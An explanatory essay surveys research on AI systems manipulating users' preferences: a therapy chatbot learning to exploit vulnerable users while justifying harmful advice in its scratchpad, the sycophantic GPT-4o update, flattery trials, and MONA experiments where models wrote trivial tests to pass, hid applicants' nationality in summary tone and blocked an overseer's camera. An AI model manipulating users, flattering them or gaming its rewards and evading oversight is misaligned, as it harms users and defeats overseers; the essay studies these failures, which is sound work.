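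The trained models often showed little or no change on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as before training. That would be expected if the harm appears only with particular users and the test does not include them. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the therapy chatbot's behaviour.

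Williams and colleagues learned more from two other checks. They gave the therapy chatbot prompts that differed only in the user's character and compared the replies. They also had language models judge replies to prompts like those used in training, which exposed the more obvious harms but missed many of the subtler ones. An outside tester would struggle to repeat this second check because it requires prompts like the developer's training data.

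When the researchers let the trained therapy chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear how closely this reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate. But it suggests that developers cannot rely on reading a model's reasoning to detect harmful advice.

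The experiment shows what a system can learn from exploitable feedback, but it cannot show that anyone's preferences changed, because its users were simulated. Even these users mostly kept their preferences. Those in the therapy task already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to supply it. Those in the advice task were undecided, but the chatbot swayed them partly by withholding facts, which changed their beliefs. The clearest behavioural result is that more of them took the harmful action, but they could have done so while wanting the same things throughout.

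In a concurrent study that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested real people and found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead annotators about answers to factual and programming questions. This makes it less likely that Williams and colleagues' result is an artefact of simulated users, although both studies concern beliefs rather than preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

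A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

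The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

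The match with myopic reward helps explain why the checks before release failed. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, but a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI later decided to add one.

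In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would probably penalise flattery that people soon tire of. But the assistant that left Alice satisfied by soothing her worries about her health was also maximising long-term satisfaction.

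The episode links user ratings to sycophancy in a real product, and the account comes from people who could inspect the training. It does not establish that the ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company also did not report whether the users had changed. Users can rate a reply higher because it is pleasant, without any lasting change in what they believe or want.

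### What real conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI assistant undermines people's judgment. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which develops Claude, used language models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. On a test set, more than 95% of the automatic ratings fell within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale.

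Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Potential problems of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Usually, a user suggested something, such as that a colleague was conspiring against them, Claude confirmed it too confidently, and the user then built on the confirmation. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs itself.

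The researchers also looked for signs that this potential harm had occurred. They found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had taken an action out of line with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said the words weren't really theirs. In this sample, they found no case of a user adopting a value judgment that conflicted with their own values.

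That last result provides little evidence about whether preferences changed. The method relies on signs within a single conversation, such as an expression of regret, but a person whose values have shifted may feel no regret because they now approve of what happened. Sharma and colleagues warn that people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing, and they treat their figures as a likely lower bound. Their standard also measures people against their own authentic values, so it already assumes whose verdict counts. This makes it a form of privileged reward, and those values can't be observed directly in a transcript.

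A separate analysis covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were substantially below average when users had made a judgment or taken an action that went against their values, and these users often showed signs of regret.

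This is much the pattern we would expect if people evaluate an interaction at its end. They approve of the conversation if they still believe what the chatbot confirmed, but not if they have had second thoughts. Training on such ratings would reward influence that lasts and discourage influence that people regret by the time they rate it. There are other possible explanations. For example, people who want agreement may both seek out these conversations and rate them generously. The researchers had no ratings for the more careful replies that the same users might have received instead.

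The share of rated conversations with potential problems also rose during the period, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

### Testing the reward before training on it

Sharma and colleagues then examined a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between responses, to measure which way its reward would push a chatbot without training one. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit unhealthy replies, such as passing moral judgment on a user's behalf, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from the first few, then from progressively larger sets, because choosing from more replies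 makes the optimisation stronger.

The share of unhealthy replies among those the preference model picked barely changed as it chose from more candidates, so overall it neither favoured nor penalised them much. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it was less of a problem than raw thumbs ratings would suggest. But it didn't correct the problem either, and it sometimes preferred an unhealthy reply to a better candidate.

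A test like this takes few resources, and a developer can run it before anyone uses the system. However, it covers only single replies to artificial prompts, and someone must first decide which replies are unhealthy. So it can measure whether a reward model favours behaviour that might influence people, but not whether that behaviour would succeed.

### A randomised trial of flattering chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that randomly assigned 2,405 participants in the United States to different chatbots to measure how the chatbots affected them. The paper first shows that flattery is common. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the chatbots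 sided with the user 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Only the sycophantic versions affirmed the user's behaviour. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

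| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points (about 43%) | −1.04 points (about 21%) |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (about 25%) | −0.49 points (about 10%) |

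The figures compare participants who got sycophantic replies with those who got non-sycophantic ones. The effects did not change significantly with the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, or when participants were told that it came from an AI system. They also persisted after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they do not seem limited to an especially vulnerable group.

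In a version of the study that covered the first and last of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on any of these measures would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

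Because the trial assigned people at random, it supports a much stronger causal claim than the Claude conversations do. But it compared two chatbots and had no group that thought about the conflict alone, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. In terms of the earlier test for influence, the trial shows that the two policies lead to different cognitive states, but not which of them departs from the natural reward evolution, or by how much.

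Of the measures in these studies, willingness to apologise is the closest to a preference. But in the experiments with imagined disputes, participants answered on behalf of someone else, so their own preferences were hardly involved. The live conversations are more informative, but their results have a simpler explanation than a change in preference. Someone may want to apologise whenever they have behaved badly, both before and after the conversation, and the chatbot may only have persuaded them that they behaved well. The 2025 version offers some support for this, because its sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may have given participants a more one-sided picture of the conflict.

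The measurements also came right after the conversation, so they could reflect a passing feeling of vindication as easily as a lasting change in how someone treats their friends.

### How to measure a changed preference

Carroll and colleagues count beliefs and moods as part of the cognitive state $\theta$, so the live conversations show a difference in $\theta$ in this broad sense. Showing that a chatbot changed someone's preferences in the everyday sense would require a different trial, in which participants evaluate the same options before and after using the chatbot instead of rating the chatbot itself. The trial would also need a control group that doesn't use the chatbot, to estimate how people's preferences would have developed anyway.

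A few questions could then distinguish a change in preferences from a mistaken view of the conflict or a passing mood. Researchers could ask participants how willing they would be to apologise if a friend they trusted had heard both sides and found them at fault. If users of the sycophantic chatbot were still less willing than other participants, a mistaken view of the conflict would be a poor explanation. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect had outlasted the mood.

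Even then, the trial would show only that people had changed. To compare the objectives, a developer also needs to know what each version of a person thinks of the same course of events. Researchers could collect some of this by describing a possible future to participants at the start and asking them to rate it, then asking those who had lived through something like it to rate it again. Alice, for example, could say what she thinks of ten weeks of reassurance and fast food in the first week and again in the tenth, whereas a thumbs-up button would collect only her later opinion.

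## Choosing how far ahead the agent optimises

Real-time reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if the interaction lasts long enough for his later enjoyment to outweigh his initial objection. Shortening the optimisation horizon, $H$, is therefore a tempting safeguard, because a designer can do it without deciding which version of Bob is right.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats short-sighted training as a way to remove an agent's incentive to change its users. But Chen (2019), describing work on YouTube's recommender system, suggested that a longer horizon removes some kinds of harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues think both views can be right, because lengthening the horizon has three separate effects.

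### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Talking someone out of a firm belief might take twenty messages. An agent trained on ten-message conversations never gets that far, so it cannot learn that the plan works. Longer conversations let the agent use this plan as well as all the shorter ones.

A longer horizon also gives influence time to repay its cost. If a system always shows Bob conspiracy theories, it loses 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each of the remaining $H-1$ steps:

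$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$ and influence earns $100H - 200$, so influence is better when $H > 2.2$. At two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction earns 20, but at three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30. Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold in their main text, but an appendix table lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with these figures.

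The example of Diana, the tired user of the AI personal trainer, has the same numbers as Bob's. A trainer with a horizon of two steps leaves her on the couch, and one with a horizon of three nudges her to exercise. Any horizon short enough to protect Bob therefore also prevents the nudge that many people would want Diana to get.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence raises the agent's reward immediately but does damage later, and that damage lowers the agent's total reward only if it falls within the horizon. An agent that counts only the click, for example, has no reason to avoid clickbait that will disillusion the user.

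### Why influence can pay in the long run

For one class of settings, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough. They call these settings 2-reward DR-MDPs. The theorem requires that:

- there are finitely many situations and actions;
- the user has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one, $\theta_{\text{old}}$;
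- transitions are deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same circumstances;
- the user moves to the new state, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a situation it can reach, and nothing can reverse the change.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step of policy $\pi$, starting from situation $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$:

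$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi_{0:h})$$

Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\varepsilon$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \varepsilon$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s'$ is the situation just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies that never cause the change. The condition means the agent can earn a higher average reward from the new version of the user than it ever could from the original one. If the condition holds, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the user once $H$ is large enough.

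The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows $\pi$. Getting there may greatly reduce the total, but it takes a fixed number of steps, so the reduction has less and less effect on the average as the interaction grows longer. The constructed policy therefore has the same long-run average as $\pi$. (These averages exist because a deterministic system with finitely many situations eventually repeats a cycle.) In a long enough interaction, its total exceeds that of any given non-influencing policy by more than $\varepsilon$ per step. A finite setting has only finitely many fixed rules that avoid the influence, so beyond some horizon this holds for all of them.

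An agent may have to optimise very far ahead before changing the user's preferences raises its total score. Suppose the change loses 1,000 points once, and the changed user then scores each step 0.1 higher than the original user could. The agent comes out ahead only after 10,000 steps. Few conversations with a chatbot last that long, but someone who uses a video app for years may well see 10,000 recommendations.

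The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because one step of inaction returns him to his natural state. It also relies on comparing scores from different versions of a person, so a change that only made the user score everything higher would meet the condition. The theorem doesn't apply when the changed user gives lower rewards in the long run, as a reader who has learned to distrust a feed probably does. A long horizon may discourage influence in those cases.

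### A case where influence pays only at middling horizons

The music app from the earlier test for influence combines all three effects. The usual music scores 1 a step, while promoting the disliked genre scores −10 twice and then, once the listener's taste has changed, 9, 8, 7 and so on. For horizons of two or more steps, promotion totals

$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1} (11-t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

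| Horizon | Usual music | Promotion | Changing the listener's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Possible, but not worthwhile |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Possible, but not worthwhile |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Possible, but not worthwhile |

Changing the listener's taste takes two steps of promotion, so the app can't do it with a horizon of one, and with a horizon of two the change comes too late to earn anything. Promotion beats the usual music when $-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{21}{2}H - 41 > 0$, which holds for whole-number horizons from 6 to 15. Its lead is largest, at 14 points, for horizons of 10 and 11. For horizons of 16 or more, the listener's boredom with the new genre outweighs the earlier gains.

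A designer who wants to leave the listener's taste alone could therefore choose a horizon of at most 5 or at least 16, but only after working out these thresholds. Carroll and colleagues expect that many kinds of influence go from impossible to possible to optimal as the horizon grows, and then stay optimal. But they also construct an artificial example in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they think anything like it is very unlikely in practice.

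### Myopic reward and clickbait

The shortest useful horizon is a single step. Myopic reward counts only the next step, scored by the user's current reward function, and the agent chooses afresh each time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_t(\theta_t)\right]$$

An agent that ignores later rewards cannot gain from making the user easier to please in the future. This protects natural Bob, because doing nothing scores 10 at the next step, while showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100.

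Making an agent myopic doesn't prevent clickbait, because the action that changes the user also brings a high immediate reward. Suppose a user who trusts a feed scores clickbait at 8 and news at 5. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example from Carroll and colleagues. Clickbait permanently disillusions the user, who then scores news at 2 and clickbait at 1. A myopic agent shows clickbait first and news from then on. Over five steps it earns 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16, while showing only news would have earned 25. The agent gains nothing from the user's disillusionment, so by the causal test this influence is a side effect.

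Myopic reward can also lock users into their current preferences. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist, a system that optimises only the immediate step keeps them that way. The myopic reading of RLHF treats a chatbot's whole reply as one step, which gives the chatbot plenty of room to persuade the user.

Short horizons also make systems less useful. An AI maths tutor optimised only for the pupil's reaction to its next message has an incentive to give away the answer.

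### Episode length and planning depth

With the same invented numbers and a horizon of five steps, the best plan under real-time reward is to show news four times and then clickbait once, for a total of 28. The clickbait goes last because the disillusionment it causes then comes after the fifth step and isn't counted.

This treats $H$ as the episode length, the number of steps before the interaction ends. $H$ can also be the planning depth. The interaction then continues beyond $H$ steps, and at every step the agent plans $H$ steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. An agent with a planning depth of five also plans to show news four times and then clickbait. But each time it replans, the clickbait is still four steps away, so the agent never shows any. With a depth of one, it shows clickbait to anyone who trusts the feed.

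Carroll and colleagues mostly use the episode-length reading. The right reading depends on the product, since a chat about a lost parcel has an end but a social media feed usually does not. If developers train a feed on short sessions, it could learn to serve clickbait whenever it detects that a session is nearly over, even though the user will be back tomorrow.

### Trading clickbait for addiction

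YouTube has tried a longer horizon on a real product, partly to reduce clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, the test was successful.

They warn, however, that the longer horizon may make fostering addiction worthwhile. We can add a habit-forming feed to the invented example. It scores 4 at each of the first ten steps, while the habit forms, and 9 at every step after that. At a horizon of 1, clickbait is still best. At horizons from 2 to 13, the best of these plans is news with one piece of clickbait at the end. From 14 steps, the habit-forming feed scores highest, by 76 to 73 at 14 steps and by a growing margin at longer horizons.

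A designer who knew these numbers could choose a horizon between 2 and 13 and avoid most of the harm. But if the habit formed after one step and every later step scored 10, the habit-forming feed would have the higher score at a horizon of 2, by 14 to 13, and no horizon would avoid both harms. In practice, designers don't know the numbers, which probably also vary from user to user. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have discovered harmful long-term strategies.

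### Systems that are less myopic than they look

A designer who chooses a short horizon still has to make sure the system has one. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system can make it behave as if it were planning ahead.

Suppose an app can open a session with a comedy clip, which leads to 20 minutes of viewing, or with an alarming clip about an illness. After the alarming clip, it usually shows a cartoon, and the session lasts 15 minutes. Occasionally it shows a long series about miracle cures instead, and the session lasts 40 minutes. The system learns from its logs to follow the alarming clip with the series. In the next batch of logs, sessions that open with the alarming clip last 40 minutes, so after retraining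 the system opens with it. The app now frightens people and then offers them cures, although it has only ever picked the video with the longest predicted session.

In general, the system has a model $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ that predicts the long-term metric if it makes recommendation $a$ in situation $s$, and it picks the recommendation with the highest prediction. In reinforcement learning, retraining the model on the latest policy's data is called policy evaluation, and picking the highest prediction is called policy improvement. Alternating the two is a standard way to find the policy that maximises the long-term metric, and it succeeds if the predictions are accurate enough. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a regularly retrained recommender's effective horizon may be the longest horizon among its metrics. They found that some practitioners already knew this informally. They add that the effect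 may be weaker in practice because long-term metrics are hard to predict, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and rearrange recommendations to add variety.

The method that selects among trained systems can also lengthen the horizon. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would improve performance, and one that is revealed, because the training method would lead a system to learn that behaviour. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive to change users hidden. To test whether it does, they had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

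| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect. Cooperating stands for any action that gives up reward now for more later, such as changing a user's interests to make them easier to predict.

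Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, often led agents in large populations to cooperate, even though each agent's own training was still completely myopic. Selection favoured agents whose earlier cooperation had left them in a good position.

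Cooperation also had causes other than a longer timescale. It appeared when selection took place after every step, and in Q-learning, a different algorithm that uses no selection. In three of five runs of myopic Q-learning, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it was mostly comparing cooperating twice in a row, for a reward of 0, with defecting twice in a row, for −½. As a result, cooperation looked about as good as defection.

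Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing readers a type of article increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable systems learn to change readers' interests. Because the researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, it can't be used to estimate how much real readers would change. It does show that changing the training method can increase a recommender's influence even when its objective stays the same.

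One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of its actions go to another agent. This removed most of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news simulation. The problem may also arise in practice. A company that runs several versions of a myopic recommender and keeps whichever retains the most users after a month is selecting over a month-long horizon, even though each version is myopic.

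### Long-term plans through an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without giving up long-term plans. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training counts one step at a time, but the reward for that step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

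Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what happens afterwards. A maths tutor could earn approval for giving a hint instead of the answer, because a teacher expects the hint to help. The agent can learn long plans this way, but training favours only steps whose value the overseer can foresee. By the causal test, the agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, though it can still gain by making its present action look good to the overseer.

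The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments designed so that an agent could earn more reward by cheating over several steps. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards while its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

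In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, which were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

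The third experiment varied the horizon directly in a small grid world. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while those with short horizons pushed in one, as intended, if the approval was accurate. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

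The approval has to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model complete the loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden signals about nationality returned. Good forecasts may be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the original contrast in the grid world, where the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA. It then replaces the perfect overseer with a learned one. In small pilot runs, the best version never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

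MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a blunder to top players at the time. MONA doesn't help when an agent can cheat in a single step, so it cannot stop a chatbot from flattering the user within one reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered those systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss of performance.

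A shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer or less effective. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also set up a long-term cheat by accident, because the set-up happens to bring short-term reward, and then exploit it.

These experiments concern agents that cheat on a task, and they involve no user whose preferences might change. If MONA were applied to Alice's assistant, the overseer would have to decide whether ten weeks of encouragement are better than ten weeks of reassurance, and so whose verdict counts. Farquhar and colleagues regard the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions as a special case of their method. In that case, the designer has already decided that the original opinions count.

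A theorem in the MONA paper shows that if the overseer's approval of an action equals the highest total reward achievable after it, MONA finds the same policy as optimising over the full horizon. For example, suppose the reward is Bob's real-time reward over five steps. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 now and allows 400 over the remaining four steps, for a total of 300. Doing nothing scores 10 now and allows 200 over the remaining steps, by converting him one step later, for a total of 210. With that approval, the myopic agent converts Bob at once. He would be protected only if the overseer disapproved of converting him.

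### Training language models over whole conversations

Language model developers have reasons to optimise over longer horizons. *Position* argues that echoing a user's beliefs or encouraging risky behaviour tends to score well in short-horizon evaluations but can conflict with the user's long-term interests. Many failures also appear only as a conversation continues. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight models on 500 conversation scenarios and finds that 94% of the failures it identifies come after the first reply. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that during ten turns of pushback, models increasingly served a user's immediate preference and ignored their long-term goal. Similarly, if Alice kept asking for fast food, her assistant would increasingly suggest it and ignore her long-term goal.

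In *FIGS*, a system prompt asking for factual replies reduced flattery in all eight models, but seven of them then failed more often to give users support they deserved.

One alternative is to train models on more than the next reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply by how well those continuations serve the user's overall goal. A tutor trained this way could learn to ask a question first, even if the pupil would rather have the answer. *InterMT* (2025) compares two ways of modelling preferences in conversations that mix text and images. One judges each reply given the conversation so far, which resembles myopic reward, and the other compares complete conversations, which is closer to final reward.

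Training an agent on long conversations is hard because a single score at the end does not show which replies contributed to it. Researchers can train a second model to estimate the value of each reply, but *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) explains that such models are difficult to train because users' reactions vary so much. The paper proposes a method that infers a reward for each turn, and tests it on maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations.

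Longer training can also reward models for changing people, depending partly on the users they train with. If a simulated user's goals never change, the model cannot learn that changing them increases its reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out more generally that training in a simulator creates no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. The model may still change real users as a side effect. A more realistic simulator, in which people can be persuaded to adopt new goals, would remove this accidental protection unless its designers also decided which goals should count towards the reward.

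Training on real conversations may remove it too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In one of its methods, the reward model takes into account a persona, a description of the user drawn from their long-term history. The training still scores individual replies, so its horizon is short. The persona could help a model respect a commitment that the user has forgotten in the moment. But if the history includes months of talking to the same assistant, the persona will also contain any preferences the assistant helped to form.

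## Objectives that keep to the change that would have happened anyway

A user's preferences can change because of the assistant or because of other things in their life, and preferences learned from their history with the assistant reflect both. One response is to ask what the user would want by now if they had never used the system. Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024 use these hypothetical preferences. Natural-shifts reward scores the agent's actions by them, and constrained real-time reward uses them to limit which policies the agent may follow.

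These objectives are attractive because the developer doesn't have to say which changes in a person are good. The developer instead accepts whatever changes would have happened without the AI system.

### Natural-shifts reward

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

This formula evaluates the situations and actions that occur under the agent's policy. Every version of the user scores step $t$, and the formula weights each score by the probability that the user would have been that version at that time if the agent had not acted. The agent's actions cannot change these weights, so it gains nothing by making the user more lenient.

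This avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause. Suppose the therapy chatbot's user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought but would have come to question them by himself after two months. From the third month on, natural-shifts reward scores everything by the preferences he would have had by then, so encouraging those patterns stops earning reward, even if the chatbot has kept the real user from doubting them.

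Bob's example illustrates the same point. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. Left alone, he returns to his natural state after one step, so influenced Bob scores the first step and natural Bob scores the other four. Over five steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −300, and always doing nothing earns −60. The best plan is to show one conspiracy theory and then stop, which earns 100 + 40 = 140. Optimizing for initial reward would have kept him a conspiracy theorist throughout.

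The improvement disappears if the agent replans at every step, as it might on an endless feed. After the first conspiracy theory, Bob is still influenced, and the agent again scores the first step of its new plan by his influenced preferences. So it shows him another and postpones stopping until the next step, where the same thing happens. Carroll and colleagues list this lock-in among their results for replanning agents. It happens because each new plan starts from the user's current state, which includes the effects of the system's previous actions. A developer could instead start from Bob's state the day before he first used the system, but would then have to estimate how he would have changed without it over a period that grows with every day of use.

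Natural-shifts reward can also favour influence outright. Derek would stay ambitious if left alone, so the objective uses ambitious Derek's scores at every step. Encouraging him throughout therefore earns 40, as it does under initial reward, however unhappy the real Derek becomes as a poet. Similarly, in the clickbait example, the objective uses the scores of a reader who trusts the feed. With the invented scores used earlier, that reader gives clickbait 8 and news 5, so five steps of clickbait earn 40 and five of news earn 25. The actual reader loses trust after the first piece of clickbait and would score the five pieces at 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12.

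In all five of Carroll and colleagues' main examples, the user would keep their starting preferences if left alone, so optimizing natural-shifts reward leads to the same policies as optimizing initial reward. The two objectives differ only for users whose preferences would have changed anyway.

### Constrained real-time reward

If judging by natural preferences doesn't prevent influence, the designer can forbid it directly:

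$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The agent maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. Carroll and colleagues proposed this objective themselves, reasoning that real-time reward looks plausible once influence is not a concern.

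The objective still lets the agent be useful in some settings. Suppose Bob's feed could also show cooking videos, which natural Bob scores at 15 and which have no effect on his views. Five videos score 75 in total, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so the agent shows them. But if each video had even a 1% chance of leading him to the conspiracy theories, the two distributions would no longer match and the constraint would exclude the videos.

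In Carroll and colleagues' table of optimal policies, inaction is optimal under this objective in all five examples, counting news as inaction in the clickbait case. They conclude that the objective may be impractically cautious. Under the definition as written, the agent could still show clickbait at the last step, because the sequence $\xi^\theta$ ends before that step takes effect, but Carroll and colleagues seem to count the last change too.

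Yet constrained real-time reward does very well by the rough marks in that table. It is the only one of the eight objectives with no policy marked as undesirable or hard to assess. This is partly because most of the examples give the agent a choice between a doubtful influence and doing nothing. In none of them is doing nothing plainly wrong, as it would be for a tutor who never teaches.

The constraint also has a loophole, because it compares probabilities and doesn't account for how the change happens. Suppose a user has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist without the system. The system would satisfy the constraint if it blocked every outside influence that could lead the user to those beliefs, then converted the user with a probability of one in ten at the same point.

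### The help that both objectives give up

Alice asked for help with her diet because she expected to falter. Suppose that without an assistant she would have given up in June. Constrained real-time reward then forbids any encouragement that would keep her going into July. Natural-shifts reward allows that encouragement, but from June on it scores her dinners by the preferences she would have had after giving up, which favor the burger. Under either objective, the assistant stops helping her keep to the diet at about the time she expected to need help.

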